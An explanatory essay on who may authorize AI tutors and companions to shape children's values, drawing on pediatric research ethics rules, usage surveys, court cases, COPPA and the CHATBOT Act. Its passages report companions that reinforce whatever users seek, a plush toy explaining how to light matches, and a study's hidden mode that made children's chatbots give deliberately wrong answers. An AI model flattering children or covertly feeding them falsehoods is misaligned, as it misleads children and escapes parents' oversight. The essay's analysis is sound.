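# Consent, assent and the shaping of values when AI tutors and companions talk with children

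## How research ethics protects children who cannot consent

AI tutors and AI companions are computer programs that talk with children. Both are conversational agents, a class that includes any system that talks with its user, from a doll with a few dozen recorded lines to a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). A child uses an AI tutor to learn, usually through a school or a parent. An AI companion is designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user, or can sustain one. The labels overlap in practice, since a child can use the same general-purpose chatbot to get help with long division and to talk about a quarrel with a friend.

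Much of what a tutor teaches is agreed fact or skill, such as the boiling point of water, and carries little value-laden influence. Value-laden influence affects what a child considers right, good or worth caring about, as when a tutor answers a question about whether to report a classmate who cheats. Parents, teachers and other children exert this kind of influence all the time without asking permission. It is much less clear who has the right to authorize a commercial product to exert it on a child whose beliefs are still forming. Parents are the obvious candidates, but schools, governments, developers and the child also have claims, and there may be some influences that nobody can authorize.

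Pediatric research ethics has dealt with a similar problem for about fifty years. Doctors, philosophers and regulators have had to work out detailed rules for when researchers may do things with uncertain effects to people too young to consent. The debate about children and AI borrows much of its vocabulary from these rules, though whether an AI product counts as research is a separate question.

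### Why consent fails and what replaces it

Consent is a competent person's informed and voluntary authorization of something that others will do to them. Children fall short of this for different reasons at different ages. A four-year-old cannot follow an explanation of a clinical trial. A fifteen-year-old often can, but may find it hard to refuse a doctor, and in most places the law does not recognize their agreement. The law usually sets a minimum age instead of assessing what each child understands.

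Barring children from research would avoid the problem of consent, but it can also harm them. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), report that new products for diseases that also occur in childhood went untested in children, and that some children then received treatments that did not work or did harm. The guidelines therefore call for including children unless there is a good scientific reason to exclude them.

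Research ethics relies on four safeguards when a child cannot legally consent. The first is parental permission, a parent's or guardian's authorization for the child to take part. The second is assent, the child's own affirmative agreement, which researchers seek in addition to permission; silence does not count. The third is that researchers must normally respect dissent, which is a child's refusal or objection, in words or behaviour, before or during the study. The fourth is a limit on risk. A review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must approve research on people before it begins and checks that all four safeguards are in place.

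Parental permission, the child's assent or dissent, and the cap on risk guard against different failures. Permission makes up for the child's lack of judgment. Assent and dissent protect the child when the adults have settled the matter among themselves. The cap protects the child when everyone agrees but is wrong, or when a parent agrees for reasons that have little to do with the child. Adults may volunteer for studies that offer them only danger, but they may not enroll their children in the same studies, however sincerely they believe in the science.

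### From the National Commission to Subpart D

The American version of these rules grew out of a series of scandals. In Tuskegee, Alabama, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis and had their parents' written permission. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The Commission published its recommendations on children in 1977 and its best-known document, the Belmont Report, in 1979.

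The Belmont Report bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires researchers to honour the choices of people who can choose and to protect people who cannot. Most children fall somewhere between these two groups. The report says researchers should let such people choose as far as they are able, and honour their objections unless the study offers a therapy they cannot get elsewhere. Beneficence, the duty to increase benefits and reduce harms, is the basis for limiting risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, which mattered because children in institutions had been convenient subjects.

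In 1983 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned the Commission's recommendations, "with some changes", into binding rules. *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects In Research* (1983) became 45 CFR 46, Subpart D (Title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The rules cover research with children that HHS conducts or supports. HHS last amended them in October 2024.

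### The American rules step by step

Under HHS rules, a child is anyone below the legal age for consenting to the procedures in the study. In most states that age is eighteen. But where state law lets sixteen-year-olds consent to a certain treatment, researchers can enrol them as adults, on their own consent, in a study limited to that treatment.

The board then has to judge how risky the study is, and the most important threshold is minimal risk. A study stays within it if the harm or discomfort that researchers expect is no more likely, and no worse, than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Under HHS guidance, boards should consider the kind of harm (physical, psychological or legal), its likelihood and its severity, and may take precautions into account. Because the test is a comparison with ordinary life rather than a list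 of approved procedures, the threshold can move as ordinary life changes.

Depending on the answer, a study falls into one of four categories.

| Kind of study | Conditions for approval | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The board confirms the level of risk | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The expected benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as favourable as that of the available alternatives | One parent can be enough |
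| More than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit, but likely to yield knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal; the experience is comparable to what such children face anyway; the knowledge is of vital importance for the disorder or condition | Both parents |
| Outside the other categories, but with a reasonable chance of helping to explain, avert or ease some serious threat to the health or welfare of children | The Secretary of HHS approves, after consulting experts and inviting public comment | Both parents |

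All four also call for the child's assent. Where the table lists both parents, one parent's permission is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child.

A study of how schoolchildren respond to music, an example in the HHS guidance, would present minimal risk. A trial of a promising leukaemia drug may be far more dangerous and still qualify for approval, because the child could benefit from it. Taking extra tissue samples from children with diabetes, purely to learn about the disease, might be approved as a minor increase over minimal risk. The same procedure would be much harder to approve for healthy children, because they have no disorder for the study to investigate. If a study offers healthy children no benefit, a local board can in effect approve it only when the risk is minimal. Anything riskier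 must go to federal officials in Washington, even if the parents give permission.

When researchers ask parents for permission, they ordinarily give them the same information an adult volunteer would get, and they normally document the parents' agreement. A board can waive permission on the same grounds as adult consent, roughly when a study poses minimal risk and researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver. It can also waive permission when asking the parents would not protect the child; the rules give neglected and abused children as the example. In that case the board must provide another protection, such as an independent advocate for the child or someone to monitor the assent process, and the waiver must be compatible with federal, state and local law.

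Assent has its own exceptions. A board may dispense with it when:

- the children are so limited in capacity that nobody could reasonably consult them;
- the study offers a direct benefit that is important to the child's health or well-being and that exists only within the research;
- the conditions for waiving an adult's consent apply.

Outside these exceptions, if a board has required assent, a child's refusal overrides the parents' permission under HHS guidance. A child who agrees still cannot take part without a parent's permission, unless the board has waived that requirement. Most research therefore requires both the child's assent and a parent's permission.

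Wards of the state get extra protection in the two riskier categories of research that require both parents' permission and do not qualify for ordinary approval on grounds of benefit. For each ward, the board must appoint an advocate who has no tie to the research, the investigators or the institution acting as guardian. The research must also either concern the children's status as wards or take place somewhere, such as a school or hospital, where most of the participating children are not wards.

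When a child in a continuing study reaches the legal age of consent, the parents' earlier permission and the child's earlier assent do not count as an adult's consent. Researchers who go on working with that person must ask for the person's consent, unless the review board waives the requirement.

Review boards must review some kinds of research with children that would be exempt with adults. For example, the regulations exempt many surveys and interviews only when the participants are adults. Research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings is still exempt when it involves children.

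### The international codes

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), first adopted in 1964, is the best-known international statement of medical research ethics. It covers children under the same rules as everyone else who cannot give free and informed consent. Researchers must obtain consent from a legally authorized representative (what American rules call permission), seek assent from anyone able to give it, and consider the preferences and values the person has expressed. They may include such people only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries only minimal risk and minimal burden. Researchers remain responsible for protecting participants even after participants have consented.

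CIOMS asks for the written permission of at least one parent or guardian. It treats assent as a process in which the child takes a meaningful part, so a single yes at the start is not enough. As adolescents approach adulthood, their agreement may be ethically equivalent to consent, and CIOMS suggests that the parents' agreement is then best thought of as "co-consent", whatever the law calls it. Parents who give permission should generally be able to watch the study as it proceeds, so that they can withdraw the child.

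The code also recognizes a "deliberate objection" by a child too immature to assent, as distinct from the crying of an infant who would cry at almost anything. Researchers must respect such an objection unless the child needs a treatment that is unavailable outside the research, the treatment has a clear prospect of clinical benefit, and both the physician and the parent or guardian consider it the best medical option. If parents press for an experimental treatment against the child's wishes and the researcher concludes that it is not in the child's best clinical interest, the researcher must overrule the parents.

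The American, Helsinki and CIOMS rules share a basic structure but differ on how much risk they allow and how they treat a child's dissent. Helsinki is the strictest on research that offers the child no benefit, allowing only minimal risk. CIOMS allows a minor increase over minimal risk if the social value is compelling and adults could not take the children's place. American boards can approve a minor increase for research on the child's own condition, and the Secretary's route has a demanding procedure but no stated upper limit on risk. Under Helsinki, researchers should respect a child's dissent, while the American and CIOMS rules allow exceptions for medical benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere.

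### What the definition of assent leaves open

Under Subpart D, assent is a child's "affirmative agreement to participate in research", and a mere failure to object does not count. The definition doesn't list what the child must understand or set an age at which researchers must start asking. Boards must consider the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and they may decide for a whole study at once or child by child. Two competent boards could therefore disagree about whether the same study of eight-year-olds needs the children's agreement.

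Under HHS guidance, adolescents who understand about as much as adults should receive similar information to adults. Younger children may need more concrete information, such as what will happen, how long it will take and whether it might hurt. Such information is sensible for a blood test, where the experience is most of what matters to a young child. It is less helpful for an intervention whose effects a child would not notice at the time. The rules do not require any written record of assent.

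Specialists were still trying to settle what "assent" means more than three decades after the rule. *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research*, a 2017 study, surveyed a panel of eighteen experts. Fourteen accepted a working definition. Seventeen agreed on what capacity to assent means, what to tell younger children and what meaningful assent requires, and fifteen agreed on what to tell adolescents. Agreement was fairly broad, but the panel was small and its conclusions do not bind any review board.

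### How many children use these systems

Children are already using AI chatbots and companions. In a nationally representative American survey of 1,211 people aged nine to seventeen, 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used one (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, October 2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least thirteen.

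Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a separate survey of 1,204 children in March 2026, found higher use in the younger group, with 58% of nine- to twelve-year-olds having used a chatbot. The October survey covered AI use in children's free time, which may explain part of the difference, since 44% of the children who used AI in the March survey did so on a school computer or tablet. The March survey is also the better guide to the use of tutors. It found that 38% of all the children had used AI learning tools, a category that includes tutors such as Khanmigo. Among children who used AI, 41% said that no parent or guardian had talked with them about using it safely. Talking about safety is different from giving permission, but the lack of such talks suggests that many parents have not really decided whether their children may use AI.

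Companion use is harder to measure because the results depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed American teenagers aged thirteen to seventeen in the autumn of 2025, found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and only 16% for casual conversation. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey of the same age group found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so at least several times a month. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports the researcher Jacqueline Nesi's caution that these numbers may be slightly high if teenagers counted any chatbot as a companion. Common Sense Media is also a party to the policy debate, and in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* it backs legislation to ban the products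 for minors. The 72% is best read as the share of teenagers who have used a system that could serve as a companion, and Pew's 16% is closer to the share who use a chatbot for company.

The March 2026 survey avoids the label by asking what children do. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it (29% of those aged nine to twelve). A quarter of the children who had done so said they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do. But when asked where they would turn first with feelings or personal problems, only 5% of all the children chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. None of these surveys included children under nine.

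### A child's question about eating animals

A nine-year-old talks with an AI companion that remembers their earlier conversations. One day the child asks whether it is wrong to eat animals, and the companion gives its opinion.

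## Should AI products for children be held to the rules for research?

Suppose a university psychologist wanted to test whether telling the nine-year-old the same opinion about eating animals would change the child's mind. A review board would first ask for the script, a permission form for the parents and a plan for seeking the child's assent. The company that runs the companion needs none of these, even if the child hears the same words.

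Critics often say that children are already in an experiment. Logan Chapman's February 2026 article in The American Prospect is titled "The Unregulated AI Experiment on America's Children". Prinstein (2025) testified to the US Senate for the American Psychological Association that young people must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment". Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch write in After Babel, a newsletter about childhood and technology, that society let social media companies "experiment on our kids" and should not make the same mistake with AI companions.

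### The case for calling it an experiment

The word is partly rhetoric, but a serious argument supports it. Nobody knows what years of talking with a companion do to a child. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, a bioethics essay by Łukasz Kamieński about chatbot toys for children as young as three, notes that the toys are too new for anyone to have studied their long-term effects. People closer to the industry agree that evidence is missing. Masiello (2025), whose consulting firm advises several AI companies, writes in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* that policymakers are having to respond "blindly".

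Some faults in AI products for children become known only after the products go on sale. Kamieński describes a test in which Miiloo, a plush toy, explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife.

A medical researcher wants knowledge as well as the patient's good, and research ethics exists largely because those aims can conflict. The maker of an AI companion has a similar conflict, since its income may depend on the child coming back. Kamieński worries that chatbot toys are likely to create an emotional bond and make children want to keep using them. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses companies "desperate for returns" on their AI investments of pushing experimental companions onto the public. In this respect a commercial release is worse than a study, whose findings may at least help other children.

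The company also has far more power than the child. It holds the transcripts, can change the product overnight and can find out which version keeps children talking longest. Masiello notes that social media companies had little incentive to share such data with researchers who might criticize their products.

Research with children needs safeguards because its effects are unknown and researchers have divided loyalties and more power than the children. If these reasons justify a review board in a hospital, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also apply when a child uses an AI product at home. Calling such a product an experiment is in one respect too generous, because a good experiment has a comparison group and results that other people can check. A company can release an AI companion to millions of children without anyone learning how it affected them.

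### What American law counts as research

American law defines research by its purpose. Under the HHS rules, as Marshall University sets them out for its researchers, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Most product releases and much product testing fall outside that definition.

Suppose a company randomly assigns nine-year-olds to two versions of a companion and measures which version they talk to longer. The method is the same as in a clinical trial, but if the company only wants to improve its product, the test is probably not research in the legal sense. It probably would be research if the same staff ran it to establish and publish a general finding about children's attachment to chatbots, even though the children's experience would be the same.

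Funding also affects which rules apply. According to West Virginia University's *45 CFR 46*, the general federal rules cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, but the special rules for children cover only research backed by HHS or by an agency that has adopted them. A company that pays for its own study of children can therefore fall outside the HHS rules even if the study is plainly research.

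The law could apply research rules on a different basis, as it already does for products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA defines research as any experiment that involves a human subject and a "test article", such as a drug or medical device, whether or not the experiment is meant to produce general knowledge. An ordinary AI companion is not a test article, but one whose maker promised that it would treat a child's anxiety might be. Critics who want research-style protection for companions are in effect asking for a rule like the FDA's that would apply whenever children are exposed to an untested product.

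Even federally funded research can avoid full review if it studies ordinary teaching. This exemption covers research in "established or commonly accepted educational settings" that specifically involves normal educational practices. The practices must also be unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required material or the assessment of their teachers. In 2018 an advisory committee to HHS found that review boards interpret "educational settings" very broadly, to include Scout meetings, soccer practice and religious education, for example. The committee took "normal" practices to be those that similar settings routinely use, or that have been shown to work with the population in question.

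The committee also noted that the exemption is the only one with neither a privacy safeguard nor a requirement of notice or voluntary participation, unless one assumes that it applies only where the federal law on student records already protects privacy. The committee added, however, that exempt research should involve minimal risk. A separate exemption for harmless behavioural interventions does not apply to children, so a researcher who wants to try a mild persuasive message on nine-year-olds can more easily qualify for an exemption if the message is part of a lesson.

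A study of an AI tutor that hardly any school uses would therefore struggle to qualify, because the practice is not yet normal. Once thousands of schools have bought the tutor, a study of it could qualify easily, even if no one has learned more about its effects.

### Books, television and advertising

The obvious objection is that children have always taken in values from things that no review board approved. Most picture books have a moral, and adults read them to four-year-olds without seeking their assent. Children also learn what to admire and want from television and advertising. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that every wave of new technology sets off a legislative reflex to "protect the children" and that chatbots are no different.

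The research rules give this objection some support because they measure risk against daily life, which includes books, cartoons and the opinions of other people's parents. If a companion is no more dangerous than these, a review board would put it in the lowest risk category. Its developer would still need permission from parents and assent from children, which a publisher does not need.

Defenders of stricter rules reply that a companion differs from a book in several ways, the first being that it adapts its answers to what the child has just typed or said. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Lerman and Chu analysed more than 30,000 snippets of chatbot conversation from Reddit and found that companions indulge and reinforce whatever the user seeks. This is weak evidence about children, since people tend to post their more striking conversations and few of those posting are likely to be as young as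 nine. But it does suggest that a child with a half-formed view about meat could leave the conversation with a firmer one.

Memory adds to this, because a companion can return to a subject weeks later and come to seem like someone who knows the child. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 children aged seven to nine a web tool that turned a favourite toy into a chatbot character. In less than two weeks of use, 36 of the 68 children whose messages they analysed tested whether the toy remembered things, and 24 asked how it felt about them, with questions such as "Do you like me?"

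Scale matters most in combination with the other two. A babysitter also adapts and remembers, but influences only a few families. A television programme reaches millions, but they all see the same thing, and any critic can watch it. A company that rewrites an AI companion's instructions can change millions of separate conversations on the same day, each in a slightly different way.

The last reply is that outsiders cannot easily observe what the companion said. A parent can leaf through a book in ten minutes. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* complains of relationships with AI "that parents cannot see or control". Kamieński reports that Miiloo, when asked about Taiwan, called the island an inalienable part of China. Parents who never raised the subject would have no reason to suspect this. Masiello's essay offers a partial answer. Many chatbots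 let users export their conversations, and a chat log, unlike a social media feed, raises privacy problems for only one user. If families donated their logs, researchers could in principle study these conversations more thoroughly than anyone ever studied bedtime stories.

These replies make a good case for treating companions differently from books. They are less convincing for a tutor that teaches long division, which may adapt and remember but says little about values. They also don't show that the rules for research are the right ones to borrow. Kamieński, for example, asks for safety certification, age limits and independent testing, which is closer to how governments regulate car seats than to how a board reviews a clinical trial.

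### A chatbot that gave wrong answers on purpose

A recent study shows what the research rules do and don't do when children use an AI product. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on 115 learners who built 119 chatbots. The abstract gives their ages as eight to eighteen, but the table of participants lists the youngest group as seven to nine. That group was the same 76 children Xiao and colleagues studied, at a summer programme in five public elementary schools. Another 24, aged ten to thirteen, attended a two-day university camp, and 15 aged fourteen to eighteen took part online over six weeks.

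The students wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for their chatbots. They also set sliders for traits such as confidence (how definitely the chatbot phrases its answers) and transparency (how openly it explains its limits and reasoning). Then they tested and revised the chatbots.

However, the students could not switch off one mode, and nothing on the screen disclosed it. Whenever a student sent a message, a separate AI model graded the chatbot's saved settings for clarity, specific rules and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent and in character but became materially wrong. This stopped only when the student's settings improved enough. Xiao and colleagues report that, for the youngest group, the mode came on just before a lesson about AI mistakes. In their example, three apples became five in a reply about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*.

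The researchers did this because students cannot learn to spot a chatbot's errors if they never see any, and a wrong number of apples does little harm. A review board approved the study, parents gave written permission and the students gave their assent. But all the students did the same activities "regardless of consent status". One family in the youngest group declined to take part in the research, and apparently their child's data was left out of the study but the child still took part in the lessons. Permission and assent covered what the researchers could learn from the children, but not what the chatbot told the children.

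Debriefing means telling participants afterwards about anything the researchers hid from them. Federal rules allow a board to approve some studies that withhold information, provided participants receive the relevant facts afterwards where appropriate. Neither paper reports a debriefing about the planted errors or mentions whether the permission forms described them. The researchers may have told the families without reporting it. The lessons did teach that chatbots make mistakes, but a child could learn that without learning that adults had planted this chatbot's mistakes.

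The omission matters because the hidden mechanism could have taught students something misleading. One middle-school student said that after the chatbot "started hallucinating a lot", adding a rule to double-check information "helped a lot". Clear rules may well make chatbots more accurate in general, but in this system better rules could also switch off the sabotage, and the student could not tell the two effects apart. The mechanism may also have given more false answers to children with sensible wishes and limited writing skills than to their fluent classmates. The grading guide for the youngest group gives "Be family friendly" as an example of a rule too vague to pass, and more than half of those children wrote rules about good manners, such as not being mean.

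### What the students called trustworthy

Of the middle-school students' 34 hobby chatbots, five gave incorrect answers by design and five gave nonsense or went off topic. One student who had built two chatbots, one of them to give false answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were built to do. High-school students more often said that a trustworthy chatbot admits its limits and sounds only as sure as it should, and their final chatbot settings were consistent with this view.

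| Age group | Chatbots | Average confidence (1 to 3) | Average transparency (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Ozturk and colleagues rightly treat these age differences as exploratory. The groups differed in setting, course length and teaching as well as in age. The researchers also never asked the youngest children about trust. They relied on settings and teachers' reports, including one about a child who could not trust a storybook character's chatbot because the character had eaten a whole picnic.

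The middle-school finding is still useful because it shows that "I trust it" can mean "it does its job". Yet when an AI model graded 1,568 messages from 61 of the middle- and high-school chatbots, it judged that only 45% adequately served the purpose the chatbots' makers had written down. A child who calls a companion trustworthy may likewise mean that it is reliably kind or fun, which is little evidence that its opinions deserve belief.

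### If a company had sold the same tool

Now suppose a company sold this chatbot builder to families with the hidden errors left in. The research rules would not apply, so the company would not have to go before a review board, seek permission or assent, or explain the false answers afterwards. Other laws might apply, including state rules on assessing risks before release, but they do not depend on the child being a research subject.

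It would be reasonable to expect more. The company could tell parents before they paid that the product sometimes gives false answers on purpose, and let them turn the feature off. It could also warn the children without spoiling the exercise, just as a teacher can say that a worksheet contains three mistakes without revealing where they are. Afterwards it could show each child which answers it had altered. These steps don't need a review board, but they do require permission and assent to cover what the product does to the child. In the university study, permission and assent seem to have covered only the data.

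### Classifying the question about eating animals

If HHS funded a study of the nine-year-old and the companion, a review board would have to decide how risky the conversation was. The board might judge the risk minimal, because nine-year-olds already hear opinions about meat from relatives, friends and cartoons. The study would then need one parent's permission and the child's assent.

But the board would have to guess whether a change of mind about meat is a harm, since it is not obviously a physical, psychological or legal one. The board could weigh the effects if the child had nightmares about slaughterhouses, refused dinner or quarrelled with a grandparent. It would have more trouble with a child who calmly adopts a new moral view, which might be a harm, a benefit or part of growing up.

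The board would also have to decide whether to assess single answers, which are easy to compare with the risks of daily life, or a whole year of conversations with a companion that remembers what the child has told it. The latter is much harder to assess, particularly because nobody can predict what will be said. And if most children of this age have already used a chatbot, the board could decide that talking with one is an ordinary experience and therefore minimal risk, in which case the companies' sales would have influenced the judgment of their products' safety.

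If the board judged the risk to be more than minimal, the study would be much harder to approve. The researchers could argue that the child benefits directly, perhaps by practicing moral reasoning, but they would have to show that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the alternatives, such as asking a parent or teacher. If they failed, the study could proceed only through federal review by the Secretary of HHS, because the child is healthy. The same conversation could therefore need the lightest or the heaviest review, depending on how the board estimates long-term effects that no long-term study has measured.

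If schools routinely used AI tutors and one raised the question in a classroom lesson on food and farming, a study of that lesson might qualify for the education exemption. Federal rules would then require neither permission nor assent.

Even a board with good data would have to decide which answers were risky. A companion that calls eating animals wrong could cause trouble in a family that raises cattle, as could one that says eating meat is fine in a family that is vegetarian for religious reasons. The board would need to know whose values to use as the standard for judging a change in the child's values, and most people would start with the parents'.

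## The view that parents should decide

Parents usually know their child better than anyone else. They can often tell whether a nine-year-old who asks about eating animals is curious, grieving for a pet or trying to avoid eating dinner. The answer also affects them, because they cook the meals and are legally responsible for the child's care. A company that serves millions of children doesn't know each child as well or have the same responsibility for their care.

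This argument has support in both American parties. In remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said a bill he had written with Democrats "would put parents in charge of how their children use AI chatbots". Ambrose, who opposes banning children from chatbots, also begins with the role of parents, arguing that controls each family can adjust should work better than one rule for everybody because families differ in how they approach technology and children differ in what they need.

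Parents also want to pass on what they believe. The political philosopher William Galston argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that raising one's children in line with one's deepest commitments is part of living by those commitments. If he is right, a companion that talks a child out of the family's beliefs may wrong the parents even if the child is not harmed.

### The child's interest and the parent's right

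Parental authority can rest on the child's interests or on the parent's own rights. People who say parents should decide often appeal to both, but the two justifications can lead to different conclusions.

In medicine, parents' authority to decide rests mainly on the child's interest. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) discusses chatbots that would explain treatments to young patients. It describes the child's welfare as the main moral consideration, with parents usually having the final say. Parents can observe a child and interpret what the child needs, but they lack the first-hand knowledge that an adult patient has of their own needs, so their judgment can fail. In England and Wales, a court can decide when a family and its doctors disagree. The American research rules treat parental permission in much the same way, which is why they limit the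 risks that a parent can accept for a child.

A right that belongs to parents themselves depends less on their good judgment. Parents may take a child to church every Sunday without showing that it is the best use of the child's time. Philosophers disagree about how far such a right goes. In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift base parents' rights on the value of a close relationship between parent and child. They argue that such a relationship requires parents to be free to share their enthusiasms and convictions, but deny that this gives them a general right to shape the child's values. Galston would allow parents more freedom to shape those values.

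Suppose a companion helps a lonely ten-year-old make friends and also conveys a mildly secular outlook that the parents reject. If the parents' authority rests on the child's interest, they have to weigh the friendships against the outlook, and someone else could reasonably object that they judged badly. If it rests on a right of their own, they can switch the companion off without showing that it did any harm.

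Suppose the parents like everything the companion says, but it keeps the child up until midnight. Their right to pass on their values has little bearing on this, and the child's interest may be a reason to overrule them. The hardest cases involve teenagers who want to ask about something their parents would punish. These parents may be the wrong people to judge the child's interest, but this may also be the subject on which they most want to pass on their values.

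### What the Constitution protects

American constitutional law recognizes parents' right to direct their children's upbringing and education. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools, because it interfered with that right. The Court tied this right to the child's needs by calling it a "right, coupled with the high duty" to prepare the child for later obligations.

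*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) gave religious parents still more authority. Wisconsin had fined three Amish fathers for keeping their children out of school after eighth grade, and the Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William Douglas partly dissented, because the Court had not found out what each child wanted.

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) is the Court's decision closest to the problem of an AI tutor. The public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to their reading lessons for young children. At first the schools told parents when teachers would use the books and let families opt out, but they later stopped doing both. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Court voted six to three to grant them a preliminary injunction, which required the schools to notify these parents in advance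 and excuse their children from the lessons while the case continued. The schools could keep the books.

The decision rested on the free exercise of religion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found that the books presented some views of marriage and gender as right and contrary views as wrong, and that presenting them this way to young children, without letting parents opt them out, burdened the parents' religious upbringing of their children. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that public education necessarily exposes children to ideas their parents reject, and that schools could not realistically give notice of every lesson that might conflict with somebody's faith.

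The ruling would not affect a companion that a family buys, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies. It could affect a public school that assigns an AI tutor. If the tutor told a class of eight-year-olds that killing animals for food is wrong, a Muslim family that sacrifices a sheep at Eid al-Adha could make much the same argument as the Maryland parents. A family of secular cattle ranchers could not use *Mahmoud* and would have to rely on *Pierce* instead. Federal appeals courts have generally refused to read *Pierce* as letting parents choose which parts of a public school's curriculum their children receive.

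Schools would also find it harder to give parents notice. The Maryland schools knew which books they had bought, but an AI tutor composes its answers during the conversation, often to questions that no teacher planned. A school could tell parents which topics the tutor will discuss, or set it to refer moral questions to the teacher, but it could not list the answers in advance. A court would also have to decide whether a tutor that describes several views of meat-eating is teaching a moral position or only mentioning that people disagree.

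These cases protect parents from the state, but they don't establish that the state may forbid other people to speak to children without a parent's permission. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority said that a state's power to support parents does not let it require their consent before children can hear or say anything. Defenders of a law that requires parental permission for chatbots would have to overcome this objection, probably by showing that chatbots are dangerous in ways that ordinary speech is not.

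### What parents permit under COPPA

Federal law already requires companies to get parental permission to collect some data from children. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, a company whose online service is aimed at children under thirteen, or that actually knows a user is under thirteen, must generally notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects the child's personal information. In research ethics this is called parental permission. The company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person who agrees is the parent, for example through a card payment. Parents can later see the data, have it deleted and refuse any further collection.

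The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Voiceprints and other biometric identifiers now count as personal information, and companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate permission from parents to disclose the data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral.

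These protections are useful, especially for a toy that records a child's voice, but they concern what the company learns about the child, and the COPPA notice does not have to mention what the product will tell the child. If a companion could work without collecting personal information, it could in principle give moral advice every night without COPPA permission. The university study with the sabotaged chatbots seems to have had the same gap.

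Many services bar users under thirteen because complying with COPPA is difficult, Mullin (2026) notes in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He adds that the vast majority of younger children who do have social media accounts set them up with their parents' consent. If chatbots follow the same pattern, some of the nine- and eleven-year-olds in the usage surveys may have a parent's permission even though no company asked for it.

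Google has tried a more open approach. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an essay for UNICEF's research office, reported in May 2025 that the company would offer its Gemini chatbot to children under thirteen with parental permission. Later accounts conflict with this. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reports that guardians can turn Gemini on or off through Google's Family Link controls, but gives a minimum age of thirteen. Mullin also lists Gemini among the services closed to younger children, so it is unclear how many children under thirteen can use it now.

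If parents can only turn a chatbot on or off, they can't let it explain fractions without also letting it discuss heaven. A parent who wants to know what it says about heaven would have to ask it, probably several times, because the answer can change with the wording of the question.

### The CHATBOT Act

Cruz introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) in April 2026 with Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff. As introduced, the bill would require permission to use a chatbot as well as permission to collect data. Children under thirteen could use a covered chatbot only through a "family account". Teenagers under eighteen would need a parent's permission to open their own account, and the parent could choose to make it a family account. If the parent did not, the main safety settings would stay locked at their most protective level.

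In a family account, parents could limit the child's time and switch off rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages. They could decide how long the chatbot may use what the child has told it. They could read a full record of the conversations and receive an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. The CIOMS guidelines give parents a similar power to watch over a study.

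Most of these controls affect how much and how intensely a child uses a chatbot. None of the controls in the original bill lets a parent decide what the chatbot may say about religion, sex or meat. A father could read the record afterwards and, if he disliked an answer, shorten the chatbot's memory or close the account. The bill also excludes products limited to education, which would probably exempt many AI tutors.

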